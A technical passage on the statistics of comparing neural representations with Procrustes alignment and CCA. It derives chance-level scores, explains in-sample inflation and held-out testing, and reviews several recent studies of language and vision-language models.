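Procrustes alignment overfits even though a rotation preserves every length and angle. Two unrelated models with 4,096 coordinates each, and equal variance in every direction, get a Procrustes score of about 0.97 on 500 stimuli. The score falls to 0.75 at about 4,100 stimuli and 0.27 at 41,000. Real activations usually have a lower chance level because most of their variance lies in few directions, but no simple count of dimensions predicts how much lower.

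### Unrelated activations with equal variance

The calculation is easiest when stimuli far outnumber coordinates. Pospisil and colleagues work through an example in which every coordinate of both models is an independent coin flip between −1 and 1. Each entry of $X^\top Y$ is then a sum of $n$ coin flips, which is roughly Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt n$. The true cross-covariance is zero, but the singular values of this noise are not. For large $d$ their histogram is a quarter circle running from 0 to $2\sqrt{nd}$, with mean $\frac{8}{3\pi}\sqrt{nd}$. There are $d$ of them, and $\|X\|_F\|Y\|_F=nd$, so

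$$s\approx\frac{d\cdot\frac{8}{3\pi}\sqrt{nd}}{nd}=\frac{8}{3\pi}\sqrt{\frac dn}\approx0.85\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

The paper checks the formula on simulated Gaussian responses, once with 50 coordinates and a varying number of stimuli, and once with 200 stimuli and a varying number of coordinates. The simulated values are close to the formula's in both cases.

The chance level is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of stimuli, so halving it takes four times as many. Gröger and colleagues state that the Procrustes baseline is of order $d/n$, which would mean that doubling the number of stimuli was enough. That rate applies to the squared entries of the cross-product, but Procrustes similarity uses the nuclear norm, which sums the singular values without squaring them.

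When $n$ is not much larger than $d$, it helps to describe the score through the stimuli instead of the coordinates. Let $K_X=XX^\top$ and $K_Y=YY^\top$ be the two $n\times n$ tables of inner products between stimuli. The squared singular values of $X^\top Y$ are the nonzero eigenvalues of $X^\top YY^\top X$, which are also those of $K_XK_Y$. The score is therefore

$$s=\frac{\sum_i\sqrt{\lambda_i(K_XK_Y)}}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}K_X\,\operatorname{tr}K_Y}},$$

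and depends on the activations only through the two tables. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) proves this equivalence in general. The right-hand side is a similarity between matrices that physicists know as the root fidelity of two quantum states.

This link supplies the value at $d=n$. Puchała, Pawela and Życzkowski (2015), in *Distinguishability of generic quantum states*, show that the root fidelity of two random states built from square Gaussian matrices tends to exactly 3/4. Their matrices are complex, but real ones have the same limit. For $d>n$ we can apply the method they use, free probability, which gives the eigenvalue distribution of products of large independent random matrices. With $c=n/d$, the average $k$-th power of the eigenvalues of $K_XK_Y/d^2$ is

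$$m_k=\frac1k\sum_{i\ge0}\binom{k}{i+1}\binom{2k}{i}c^i .$$

The score is the average square root, so we need $k=\tfrac12$. The factor $\binom{1}{i}$ is then zero for every $i$ above 1, and only two terms remain:

$$s\to2\Big(\frac12-\frac c8\Big)=1-\frac{n}{4d}\qquad(d\ge n).$$

At $n=d$ this gives 3/4, which agrees with Puchała and colleagues. For $d<n$ the same method reproduces $0.85\sqrt{d/n}$, times a correction factor whose first terms are $1-\frac{d}{10n}$. Centering the activations replaces $n$ with $n-1$ throughout. The table shows the resulting similarity and the mean canonical correlation for two unrelated models, each with 4,096 coordinates and equal variance in every direction.

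| Stimuli $n$ | Procrustes score by chance | Mean canonical correlation by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 4,097 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 8,193 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 16,400 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 41,000 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 410,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With many stimuli, the two columns agree. Whitening barely changes activations that already have equal variance in every direction, so CCA and Procrustes solve nearly the same problem. Limiting Procrustes to a rotation doesn't protect it from overfitting here. Its protection comes from weighting directions by their variance, which only helps when the variances differ.

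### Why the score approaches 1 in high dimensions

Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}\approx0.016$, and their lengths differ by only about a percent. Each model's 500 activation vectors are therefore nearly perpendicular to one another and nearly equal in length. A rotation can map any set of perpendicular vectors onto any other set with the same number and lengths, however we pair them.

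What remains is the small disagreement between the two tables of angles. If we scale the vectors to unit length, both tables are close to the identity matrix, and expanding the score to second order gives

$$1-s\approx\frac{1}{8n}\,\|K_X-K_Y\|_F^2 .$$

Each off-diagonal entry differs between the models by about $\sqrt{2/d}$, and there are roughly $n^2$ of them, so the right-hand side is about $n/4d$, as before. With 500 stimuli, these differences add up to a loss of only 0.03. A score of 0.97 on such data shows that both models have high-dimensional activations, but not whether they represent the same prompts in the same way.

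### Why real activations have a lower chance level

If the variance is spread evenly over $r$ directions and is zero in the others, the formulas hold with $r$ in place of $d$. For 500 stimuli and $r=50$, the chance level is about 0.27 whatever the hidden dimension, instead of 0.97. CCA's chance level would fall only if the other directions had exactly zero variance.

For activations of any distribution, we can bound the chance level by randomly re-pairing the stimuli. The squared correlation between two centered columns then averages exactly $1/(n-1)$. Summing over all pairs of columns, weighted by their variances, shows that $\|X^\top Y\|_F^2$ averages $\|X\|_F^2\|Y\|_F^2/(n-1)$. If $r$ is the smaller of the two ranks, the sum of $r$ singular values lies between the Frobenius norm and $\sqrt r$ times the Frobenius norm. The root mean square of the chance score therefore lies between

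$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{r}{n-1}} .$$

With 500 stimuli and full-rank activations, the Procrustes similarity that arises by chance can be anywhere from 0.045 to 1. It is close to 0.045 when one direction carries almost all the variance, and otherwise depends on how the variance is spread across all the directions.

Replacing $r$ with an effective rank can greatly underestimate the chance level. Take two unrelated models in which one direction carries 90% of the variance and the other 4,095 share the remaining 10% equally. A common measure of effective dimensionality, the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares, is 1.2. Putting 1.2 into the formula gives a chance level of 0.04 at 500 stimuli, while the two tables of inner products give about 0.14. Most of the difference comes from the 4,095 low-variance directions, which the rotation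 aligns almost perfectly by chance, adding nearly 0.10 to the score.

The tail is more misleading when the dominant directions agree. Suppose the two models share the dominant direction perfectly and are unrelated in the other 4,095, so the population score is 0.90. In a fit on 500 stimuli, the shared direction contributes 0.90 and the tail about 0.097, giving an in-sample score of about 0.997. A reader would think the models were nearly identical, although they share only one direction in 4,096.

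Pospisil and colleagues compared the last hidden layers of two ResNet-50 image classifiers that were trained differently, using random subsets of 100 of the 2,048 units. They treated the score on the full set of 432,064 images as the true score. With few images, the in-sample score was up to three times too high. Across 1,000 subsets, each scored on samples of 50 images, the error was *larger* where the effective dimensionality was lower, with a correlation of −0.31. The calculation above concerns unrelated activations, so this result does not contradict it. When two models are related, the error also depends on their true similarity, and subsets with high effective dimensionality may have been more similar to begin with, leaving less room for inflation. Still, a low effective rank does not guarantee a small error. The reliable way to find the chance level for a given spectrum is to shuffle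 the pairs, and Gröger and colleagues use this method to build calibrated scores.

### Inflation when the models are related

The fit inflates the numerator for related models too. The nuclear norm is convex, so the norm of an average of matrices is at most the average of their norms. The sample cross-covariance (with divisor $n-1$) therefore satisfies $\mathbb E\,\|\hat\Sigma_{XY}\|_*\ge\|\Sigma_{XY}\|_*$. Convexity also shows that the average in-sample value can only fall or stay level as stimuli are added, because the cross-covariance of $n$ stimuli is the average of the $n$ matrices we get by leaving out one stimulus at a time. Researchers can quickly check for inflation by refitting on random subsets of increasing size. If the score is still falling when the subset reaches the full set of stimuli, it is still inflated. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the inflation is gone, because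 the chance level itself changes slowly when $n\ll d$. In the equal-variance case, it drops only from 0.99 to 0.97 between 200 and 500 stimuli.

The guarantee does not extend to the normalized score, whose denominator also varies. With a single coordinate, the Procrustes score is the absolute correlation, and sample correlations are slightly too low on average. For Gaussian data with a true correlation of 0.5 and 20 stimuli, the sample correlation averages about 0.49. When many directions have comparable variance, the denominator varies little and the numerator's upward bias dominates. The ratio can be too high or too low if one direction has most of the variance.

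We can also calculate how large the inflation is for related models. Let the second model be a rotated copy of the first plus independent noise, with equal variance in all directions, so that the population score is $\rho$. After undoing the true rotation, the cross-covariance is $\rho$ times the identity plus sampling noise. The symmetric half of this noise averages out. The antisymmetric half is equivalent to a small spurious turn, which the fitted rotation follows, and the resulting gain is proportional to the square of the noise. For $d/n$ well below $\rho^2$,

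$$\mathbb E[s_{\text{in}}]\approx\rho+\frac{1-\rho^2}{4\rho}\cdot\frac dn .$$

With 4,096 coordinates and 41,000 stimuli, a true score of 0.5 appears as about 0.54, whereas a true score of 0 appears as 0.27. The error also shrinks faster for related models as stimuli are added, in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Simulations by Pospisil and colleagues likewise show the most inflation in the in-sample score when the true similarity is low. When stimuli are plentiful, low scores need more correction than high ones. When $n$ is below $d$, high scores are no more reliable than low ones, as the 0.997 above shows.

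### The part of the rotation that the data leave open

With fewer stimuli than coordinates, the fit determines only part of the rotation. The centered activations of 500 stimuli span at most 499 dimensions in each model. The data determine how the best rotation maps the first model's 499-dimensional span onto the second's. The rotation must also map the remaining 3,597 dimensions of the first model onto the remaining 3,597 of the second, but every way of doing this gives the same score because no stimulus in the fit has any component in those dimensions.

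These leftover dimensions account for 77% of the rotation's free parameters. In the formula $\hat Q=UV^\top$, they correspond to the singular vectors whose singular value is zero. How software fills in these vectors depends on the algorithm and rounding errors, so two programs can return the same score but very different rotations. A program that keeps only the singular vectors with nonzero singular values returns a matrix that sends everything outside the span to zero, so the matrix is not a rotation.

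The undetermined part of the map has no effect on the in-sample score, but it does affect how the map transforms new vectors. If activations have equal variance in all directions, a new stimulus has on average $499/4096\approx12\%$ of its squared length inside the span, and an arbitrary rotation moves the other 88%. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions, so the share inside the span is usually much larger.

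Anyone using the map to transfer a concept direction $v$ can compute this share as $\|Pv\|^2/\|v\|^2$, where $P$ is the projection onto the span of the first model's centered fitting activations. A difference between the mean activations of two groups of fitting stimuli always has a share of 1. A direction computed from other prompts, or taken from a classifier's weights, may have a share far below 1, and the map sends the rest of it to a direction unrelated to the concept. A share near 1 means that the fitting data determine where the map sends $v$, but with 500 noisy stimuli the result may still be inaccurate.

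### Fitting the rotation on the concept directions themselves

To test whether two models share a set of concepts, researchers may compute one direction per concept in each model and fit the rotation on those directions. With 20 concepts, the matrices have 20 rows and thousands of columns. The score then depends only on the two $20\times20$ tables of inner products. If the directions have unit length, each table is determined by 190 cosines, one per pair of concepts.

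If the directions are perpendicular to one another in both models, both tables are the identity and the score is exactly 1. It stays 1 if we pair "honesty" in one model with "the color red" in the other, or if we replace every direction in one model with random perpendicular vectors. Twenty random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular and score 0.999. If they are random within a 100-dimensional subspace of each model, their cosines are typically around 0.1 and they still score $1-20/400=0.95$.

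The way the directions are computed can also make the tables agree. A common method takes the mean activation for each concept and subtracts the mean activation over one set of neutral prompts, so every direction contains the same subtracted vector. If the neutral mean and the concept means are unrelated and equally long, every pair of directions has a cosine near 0.5 in any model. The two tables then agree, and the score is close to 1 for every pairing. Subtracting the average direction first removes the shared vector, but the resulting points are equally spaced in both models, so a rotation can still align them in any order.

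Even an outright contradiction between the models lowers the score less than one might expect. Suppose that in both models the 20 directions form ten close pairs with a cosine of 0.8, and all other cosines are zero. Suppose also that the models disagree about every pair. In each group of four concepts, the first model places A near B and C near D, while the second places B near C and D near A. For each group the eigenvalues of the first table are 1.8, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The two tables have the same eigenvectors, but two of the eigenvalues are exchanged in the second table, so the score without centering is

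$$s=\frac{1.8+\sqrt{1.8\cdot0.2}+\sqrt{0.2\cdot1.8}+0.2}{4}=0.80 .$$

The score is 0.80 even though the models agree on none of the close relations. Agreement would have produced a score of 1, so the usable range is only 0.80 to 1.

A fit on concept vectors can be informative when the concepts have a rich and distinctive pattern of similarities. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) applies Procrustes to vectors for the numbers 1 to 9, taken from the language models BERT and Qwen2.5-Math on numerical tasks, to estimate how much of the geometry between the numbers is shared. The paper also measures whether the cosine between two numbers' vectors falls as the difference between the numbers grows, which would give the cosines a definite structure. But nine vectors have only 36 cosines between them. If a fit uses one vector per number at full width, nine random vectors in 768 dimensions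 would give a Procrustes score of 0.997. A low residual in such a fit is therefore informative only when compared with the residual for numbers paired in the wrong order.

A rotation fitted on 20 directions also can't be used to predict where a twenty-first will map. If the new direction is perpendicular to the 20, the data don't constrain where it maps in the second model, so its image there is arbitrary. To test whether concept directions correspond, researchers have to fit the rotation on unrelated stimuli and then apply it to the concept directions.

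### Estimating the population score from limited samples

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* asked how many stimuli an accurate Procrustes distance requires, and noted that the answer would require a probabilistic theory. Pospisil and colleagues supply part of that theory. They prove that with $d$ coordinates and $n$ stimuli, the error of the in-sample squared distance, divided by $d$, is at most of order $d/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. The coin-flip example has an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the worst case is at least that large. If $d$ doubles, keeping the worst-case error fixed therefore takes between two and four times as many stimuli, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both bounds shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, so no analysis can guarantee a faster worst-case rate for the usual score.

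Their alternative estimator targets the biased part, the nuclear norm of the cross-covariance, which is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_{XY}\Sigma_{XY}^\top$. The bias comes from the square root, because whole powers of the matrix have unbiased estimates. A single stimulus gives an unbiased estimate of $\Sigma_{XY}$, and multiplying estimates from *different* stimuli gives an unbiased estimate of the product. The method therefore replaces the square root with a polynomial and estimates each power separately. The remaining bias is the gap between the polynomial and the square root. The user sets a limit on this bias, and an optimization picks the coefficients that balance bias against variance. A tighter limit requires higher powers, whose estimates are noisier.

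One test of the estimator used recordings from the visual cortex of seven mice, with groups of 40 neurons and 400 images. Comparing two groups' responses to different images should give a score of 0. The new estimator gave about 0, while the usual score was too high. Comparing a group with itself on repeated showings of the same images should give 1, but here the new estimator did worse than the usual score, and its confidence intervals covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. For the real comparison between different groups, it gave values near 0.5 with equally wide intervals. Using all of the roughly 2,800 images narrowed the likely range to between 0.25 and 0.75.

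These recordings are much noisier than a language model's activations, which are the same each time the model processes a given prompt. But the estimator's variance grows with the number of coordinates, and 4,096 is far more than 40. The tests give no reason to expect a usable estimate from 500 prompts at full width. If the activations are first reduced to a few dozen dimensions, the estimator is a reasonable second check on a low score.

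A perfect correction may be impossible, because Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that the squared Procrustes distance has no unbiased estimator when an experiment samples both the inputs and the neurons at random. In their proof, every neuron of the first system responds to inputs in the same way. Each neuron of the second system responds in that way with probability $p$ and in an unrelated way otherwise, so the true squared distance is $2-2\sqrt p$. The expected value of any estimator based on a fixed number of neurons is a polynomial in $p$. Since $\sqrt p$ is not a polynomial, the expected value cannot equal the true squared distance over any range of $p$.

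This setting suits neuroscience, where electrodes record only a small fraction of the cells, but with language models researchers record every coordinate and sample only the stimuli. A similar argument still applies. Let each model have one coordinate, equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the two agree on a stimulus with probability $p$. The squared distance is $2-2|2p-1|$, which has a corner at $p=\tfrac12$. The expected value of any estimator based on $n$ independent stimuli is again a polynomial, which has no corners, so no estimator can be unbiased for every pair of models, although the bias can be small for many of them. In this example the corner is at a true score of zero, where the usual estimate is also most inflated.

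## Testing the fitted map on held-out stimuli

Testing the fitted map on held-out stimuli avoids the inflation of in-sample scores, which no general formula can remove. Two unrelated models then score zero on average, regardless of their hidden dimension or the number of stimuli. However, the held-out score underestimates the similarity of related models. With 500 stimuli and 4,096 coordinates, even two models related by an exact rotation can score as low as 0.12.

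### The procedure

1. Sort the stimuli into groups that share a topic, a template or a source text, and assign whole groups to either the training part or the test part.
2. Split the training part again, also by group, into an inner fitting part and an inner validation part.
3. For each candidate layer, truncation rank $k$ and ridge penalty, estimate the column means, the principal components and the map on the inner fitting part, and score the result on the validation part. Keep the setting that scores best. (The next section discusses how to choose $k$ and the penalty.)
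4. With that setting, estimate the means, components and map again on the whole training part.
5. Freeze all of them, apply them to the test part, and compute the score once.

For example, 500 prompts on 50 topics could be split into 40 topics for training and 10 for testing, with 8 of the 40 training topics used for validation.

Splitting by group matters most when tokens are the stimuli. If each sentence has 25 tokens and a researcher randomly assigns 80% of tokens to training, a typical test token has about 19 tokens from its own sentence in the training set. The test then measures how well the map handles sentences it was already fitted on.

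Which stimuli to hold out together depends on the claim. In Yuan and Su's study, each instance of a concept appears in six forms. A random split would put the English version of an instance in the training set and the Python version in the test set. Holding out whole instances tests whether the map works for new examples of familiar concepts, and holding out whole concepts tests whether it works for new concepts.

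Principal components, like the map, need to be estimated without the test prompts, even though PCA uses only one model's activations at a time. When there are fewer stimuli than coordinates, components estimated on all 500 prompts include directions that exist only because of particular test prompts. The map then appears to cover more of the test activations than it would of new ones.

The inner split prevents overfitting in the choice of layers. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers. Suppose the models are unrelated and each pair's test score has a standard error of 0.1. If the errors were independent, the best of the 1,024 scores would be about 0.32. Neighboring layers have similar scores, so the actual inflation is smaller, but a researcher who picks the layer pair by its test score still reports a number that is too high.

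With few groups, a single test part is small and the score depends heavily on which groups it contains. Cross-validation uses the groups more fully by dividing them into, say, five folds, repeating steps 2 to 5 with each fold as the test part, and averaging the five scores. For CCA, the researcher has to score each fold before averaging, because the order and signs of the fitted pairs can change from fold to fold. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026), which compares language-model activations with brain recordings, averages correlations across folds after Fisher's transformation $z=\operatorname{artanh} r$. This makes a difference only when the folds disagree a lot. For example, correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 average 0.70 directly and 0.77 if they are transformed, averaged and converted back.

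### Which score to compute

For CCA, the held-out score is the correlation of each fixed pair of projections over the test stimuli:

$$r_i=\operatorname{corr}\big(X_{\text{test}}\,\hat w_i,\;Y_{\text{test}}\,\hat v_i\big),$$

where $\hat w_i$ and $\hat v_i$ are the weight vectors from the training part. The researcher keeps the pairs in their training order and keeps the signs. Among unrelated models about half of the $r_i$ are negative, and they average zero. Taking absolute values would raise the average to about 0.08 with 100 test stimuli. Reporting the largest of 64 correlations instead of the one that ranked first in training would raise it to about 0.24.

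Running CCA again on the test stimuli fits a new map, which overfits those stimuli, instead of testing the original map. With 64 components per model and 100 test stimuli, at least $2\cdot64-99=29$ of the refitted correlations equal exactly 1, even for unrelated models. This mistake is easy to make because many software packages have a single function that fits CCA to two matrices and returns the correlations, so passing it the test matrices refits the map.

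For Procrustes, the closest counterpart of the in-sample score $s$ uses the same formula with the rotation fixed:

$$s_{\text{out}}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\big(\hat Q^\top X_{\text{test}}^\top Y_{\text{test}}\big)}{\|X_{\text{test}}\|_F\,\|Y_{\text{test}}\|_F}.$$

We subtract the training means from both test matrices. If $\hat Q$ is a full rotation, $s_{\text{out}}$ is a single cosine between the mapped and actual activations, computed over all test stimuli together. Averaging the cosines of individual stimuli gives a similar number when the activation vectors have similar lengths.

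Explained variance is a stricter score:

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\|Y_{\text{test}}-b\,X_{\text{test}}\hat Q\|_F^2}{\|Y_{\text{test}}\|_F^2}.$$

The scale factor $b$ also comes from the training part. If both models' activations have the same total variance, the best $b$ in training equals the in-sample score $s_{\text{in}}$, and the held-out explained variance is

$$\mathrm{EV}=2\,s_{\text{in}}\,s_{\text{out}}-s_{\text{in}}^2 .$$

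Held-out explained variance is negative whenever the held-out score $s_{\text{out}}$ is less than half of the in-sample score. The mapped activations then predict the held-out activations worse than the training mean does. A negative value doesn't show that the models are unrelated, since an overfitted scale $b$ is enough to cause it. Reporting $s_{\text{out}}$ along with explained variance lets readers tell whether the map's predictions point in the wrong direction or point in roughly the right direction but are too large.

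### Precision for a given test size

A held-out correlation $r$ over $m$ independent test stimuli has a standard error of about $(1-r^2)/\sqrt m$.

| Test stimuli $m$ | $r$ near 0 | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

With 100 test stimuli, a single pair of projections must have a correlation of about 0.2 to be distinguishable from zero. Averaging over many pairs gives a more precise estimate. For unrelated models, the mean correlation of $k$ pairs on $m$ test stimuli has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{km}$, or 0.0125 for 64 pairs and 100 stimuli.

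In these formulas, $m$ is the effective count. If 2,000 test tokens come from 80 sentences and dependence within sentences raises the variance sevenfold, as in the earlier token example, the standard error for $r$ near 0 is 0.06 instead of 0.02. For Procrustes, the simplest way to estimate the standard error is to compute $s_{\text{out}}$ separately for each test group and divide the standard deviation of these scores by the square root of the number of groups. For example, if the scores for ten test topics have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.03.

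These standard errors are for a single map, held fixed after fitting. A map fitted on other training stimuli would have scored differently, and measuring that variation requires repeating the whole procedure with new splits.

### An exact rotation that 500 stimuli cannot recover

Suppose the second model's activations are an exact rotation of the first's, $Y=XR$, with 4,096 coordinates and equal variance in every direction, so the population score is 1. A researcher fits Procrustes on 500 stimuli and gets an in-sample score of 1, which happens to be correct.

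As the previous section explained, the data determine the rotation only within the span of the stimuli, and a new stimulus has on average a fraction

$$f=\frac{n-1}{d}=\frac{499}{4096}\approx0.12$$

of its squared length inside the span. The map sends this part to the right place and the other 88% to an arbitrary one. The held-out score is therefore 0.12 for two models that are identical up to a rotation.

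The other scores depend on whether the software sends the 3,597 undetermined dimensions to zero or rotates them arbitrarily.

| Undetermined dimensions | $s_{\text{out}}$ | Cosine of mapped and actual activations | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to zero | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Rotated arbitrarily | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.76 |

The zero-filled map makes no prediction outside the span, so its squared error is 88% of the total. The completed rotation adds a wrong prediction of full length there, which doubles the error to 176%. The zero-filled map has the higher cosine because its predictions don't include this wrong part. Papers that report a held-out cosine or explained variance with fewer stimuli than coordinates need to state which map produced it. The score $s_{\text{out}}$ is the same for both maps, since its denominator contains the unmapped activations.

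If two researchers each fit a zero-filled map on their own 500 stimuli, their maps would also be very different, with a correlation of about $n/d$, or 0.12 again. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) find the same ratio for two linear networks that learn one noise-free relation from separate samples. The networks' learned weights correlate at $n/d$ when $n$ is below $d$.

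CCA gives a different result for the same data. If the software picks the shortest weight vectors that fit the training data, each fitted pair satisfies $\hat v_i=R^\top\hat w_i$, so the two projections agree on every new stimulus and all 499 held-out correlations equal 1. For unrelated models the correlations would average zero, so the test separates the two cases. But CCA scores only the directions it has fitted, not the other 3,597. A report of a held-out CCA score should therefore include the number of pairs and the share of each model's test variance that their directions cover.

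### When 500 stimuli are enough

The fraction $f$ is low in this example because the variance is spread over 4,096 directions. If all the variance lay in 50 directions, any 51 stimuli in general position would span them, and the map fitted on 500 would score 1 on new stimuli. If noise lowers the population score to 0.5 and the variance is equal across the 50 directions, 500 stimuli give an in-sample score of about 0.54 and a held-out score of about 0.46, both close to the population score. Getting the same scores with 4,096 directions takes 41,000 stimuli.

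A dominant direction also raises the held-out score and makes it less informative. In the previous section's example, two models share only one direction, which carries 90% of the variance. Their in-sample score on 500 stimuli is 0.997, and their held-out score is 0.90, which is the population score. If the second model is instead an exact rotation of the first, the held-out score is 0.91. Held-out testing therefore removes the inflation but barely distinguishes a complete match from a match in a single direction. Scoring the low-variance part separately does distinguish them. When the leading component, estimated on the training stimuli, is removed from both models, $s_{\text{out}}$ on the remainder is 0.12 for the exact rotation and 0 for the models that share one direction.

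### How far held-out scores err low

A rotation fitted on a finite sample does worse on new stimuli than the best rotation would. With plentiful stimuli we can calculate the loss for the previous section's example of a rotated copy with added noise and population score $\rho$. The small spurious turn that raises the in-sample score lowers the held-out score by the same amount:

$$\mathbb E[s_{\text{out}}]\approx\rho-\frac{1-\rho^2}{4\rho}\cdot\frac dn .$$

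The population score then lies midway between the in-sample and held-out scores, but only when $d/n$ is well below $\rho^2$. In the exact-rotation example with 500 stimuli, the in-sample score is correct, so the whole gap of 0.88 is error in the held-out score. For unrelated models, the gap of 0.97 is entirely error in the in-sample score. A researcher therefore can't tell from the size of the gap which score is closer to the population score.

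A similar argument applies to the leading pair in CCA. The first population canonical correlation is the highest correlation that any fixed pair of projections can have in the population, so a fitted pair's held-out correlation will, on average, equal or underestimate it.

A low held-out score can still be strong evidence that two models are related. In the isotropic example, unrelated models tested on 100 stimuli would score 0 on average, with a standard error of about 0.002, so chance is very unlikely to produce a score of 0.12. However, that score is a poor estimate of how closely the models are related.

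### Learning curves

Plotting $s_{\text{in}}$ and $s_{\text{out}}$ against the number of training stimuli shows whether more stimuli would change the result. To make the plot, the researcher holds the test part fixed and fits the map on increasingly large random subsets of the training groups. For 4,096 coordinates with equal variance, the two extreme cases look like this.

| Training stimuli $n$ | Exact rotation, in-sample | Exact rotation, held-out | Unrelated, in-sample | Unrelated, held-out |
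|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 4,097 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

At 500 stimuli, the in-sample scores of the two cases differ by only 0.03. The held-out curves differ from the smallest $n$ onward, with one rising steadily and the other staying at zero. If a held-out curve is still rising at the largest $n$, the score depends as much on the number of stimuli as on the similarity of the models. Once the in-sample and held-out curves nearly meet, both are close to the population score for that kind of stimulus.

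*Before the Choice* (2026) gives an example from probing, where a classifier predicts a property from a model's activations, which here have 5,376 coordinates. As the training set for one of the paper's control probes grew from about 218 to 421 to 852 examples, the probe's score rose from 0.394 to 0.621 to 0.752. A further step brought the score to 0.886 on families of stimuli absent from its training set. If the researchers had stopped at 218 examples, they might have concluded that the activations held little information about the property.

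The held-out score of an unpenalized linear map does not always rise steadily as training examples are added. With noisy data, the test error peaks near $n=d$, where the map has just enough parameters to fit every training example and does so with extreme weights. Umar and Laio find this pattern in simulated linear networks with 200 inputs. A drop in a regression score near $n=d$ is therefore a property of the fit, and a ridge penalty reduces it. A rotation cannot have extreme weights, so Procrustes has no comparable peak.

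### A held-out SVCCA comparison

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) ask whether one language model's final activations, after a linear map, can replace another's. As a first check, they use SVCCA, which runs CCA on the leading principal components. They fit the components and the CCA directions on 10,000 training examples, freeze both, and compute correlations on 2,000 test examples. They do this with 64 and 128 components, repeat it on three random subsamples, and run a control that shuffles one model's activations before the fit. They report consistently high correlations among the embedding models they compare.

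The sample sizes make this a sound design. With 64 components and 10,000 training examples, two unrelated models would have a mean in-sample correlation of about 0.07 and a maximum of about 0.16, so there is little overfitting even in the training scores. With 128 components, the figures are 0.10 and 0.22. On the test examples, the correlation between a single pair of unrelated projections would have a standard error of about 0.02. Refitting on the 2,000 test examples would have been worse than using the training scores, because the maximum chance correlation with 64 components would then be 0.35. The design can't measure how well the models match outside the leading components.

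In the paper's other tests, the researchers fit a linear map from one model's activations to another's, pass the mapped activations to the second model's output layer, and check the answers. With final-layer activations from 4,000 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3-8B's output layer answered 70 of 100 test questions correctly, as many as Qwen alone. Llama with Qwen's output layer answered 58 correctly, the same as Llama alone. With middle-layer activations, accuracy was 0% in both directions, although according to the paper the map fitted the training pairs "to machine precision".

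Overfitting is unlikely to explain this result, because the fit used about 1.55 million token pairs and had at most 4,097 coefficients for each output coordinate. A linear map could fit that many pairs exactly only if the two models' activations were related by an exact linear map, and then the fit would carry over to new questions. The reported residual of about $10^{-12}$ more plausibly measures how accurately the software solved the equations. The 0% score may have come from the output layer, which is trained to read final-layer activations. If the mapped middle-layer activations went straight to that layer, as the description suggests, even a perfect map could have failed. Running the second model's own middle-layer activations through the same output layer would have shown what score a perfect map could reach.

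Gorbett and Jana also plot a learning curve for a map from Olmo-3-7B to Llama-3-8B. Test loss falls quickly between 100 and 1,000 training samples and then levels off at about 0.86, while training loss rises from 1.41 at 1,000 samples to 1.54 at 6,000. They interpret the rising training loss as overfitting, but it is closer to the opposite, because a map with a fixed number of free parameters fits a larger sample less closely. Overfitting would show as a rising test loss. Training loss is also higher than test loss throughout, which is odd and suggests that the two losses are not on the same scale.

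### Emotion directions in vision-language models

In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) fit the map on stimuli unrelated to the concepts they test. They compute directions for six emotions in three models that process images and text, with 4,096-coordinate activations in each. They then show two models the same 3,000 images, fit a rotation on the activations, freeze it, and apply it to the emotion directions. One version uses faces with neutral expressions, and the other uses general photographs from ImageNet.

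Before mapping, the Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL directions for the same emotion have a mean cosine of 0.00. After mapping, the mean is 0.70 with the rotation fitted on neutral faces and 0.47 with the one fitted on ImageNet. Adding the mapped directions to Qwen3-VL's activations raised the log-probability of the matching emotion word by 4.11 with the neutral-face rotation and 3.33 with the ImageNet rotation, compared with 4.96 for Qwen3-VL's own directions. Unmapped directions had essentially no selective effect.

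The paper's learning curve shows the effect of low effective rank. The mean cosine is 0.38 with 100 neutral faces and rises to 0.70 with 3,000. If the activations had equal variance in all directions, even an exact rotation fitted on 100 images would reach only $99/4096\approx0.02$. Much of the length of the emotion directions must therefore lie in the few directions that 100 faces span, even though the researchers had projected the directions in which neutral stimuli vary most out of the emotion directions before the test. Both curves rise at every step up to 3,000 images, so the final cosines are probably still too low.

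The same paper shows that an in-sample fit on the concept directions would have established little. Fitting and scoring a rotation on all six pairs of emotion directions gives cosines of 0.98 to 1.00 between these two models, but replacing one model's directions with random ones still gives 0.87. When the researchers fit the rotation on five emotions and test it on the sixth, the real directions score between 0.13 and 0.45, depending on the stimuli used to compute them, while the random directions score between 0.00 and 0.02.

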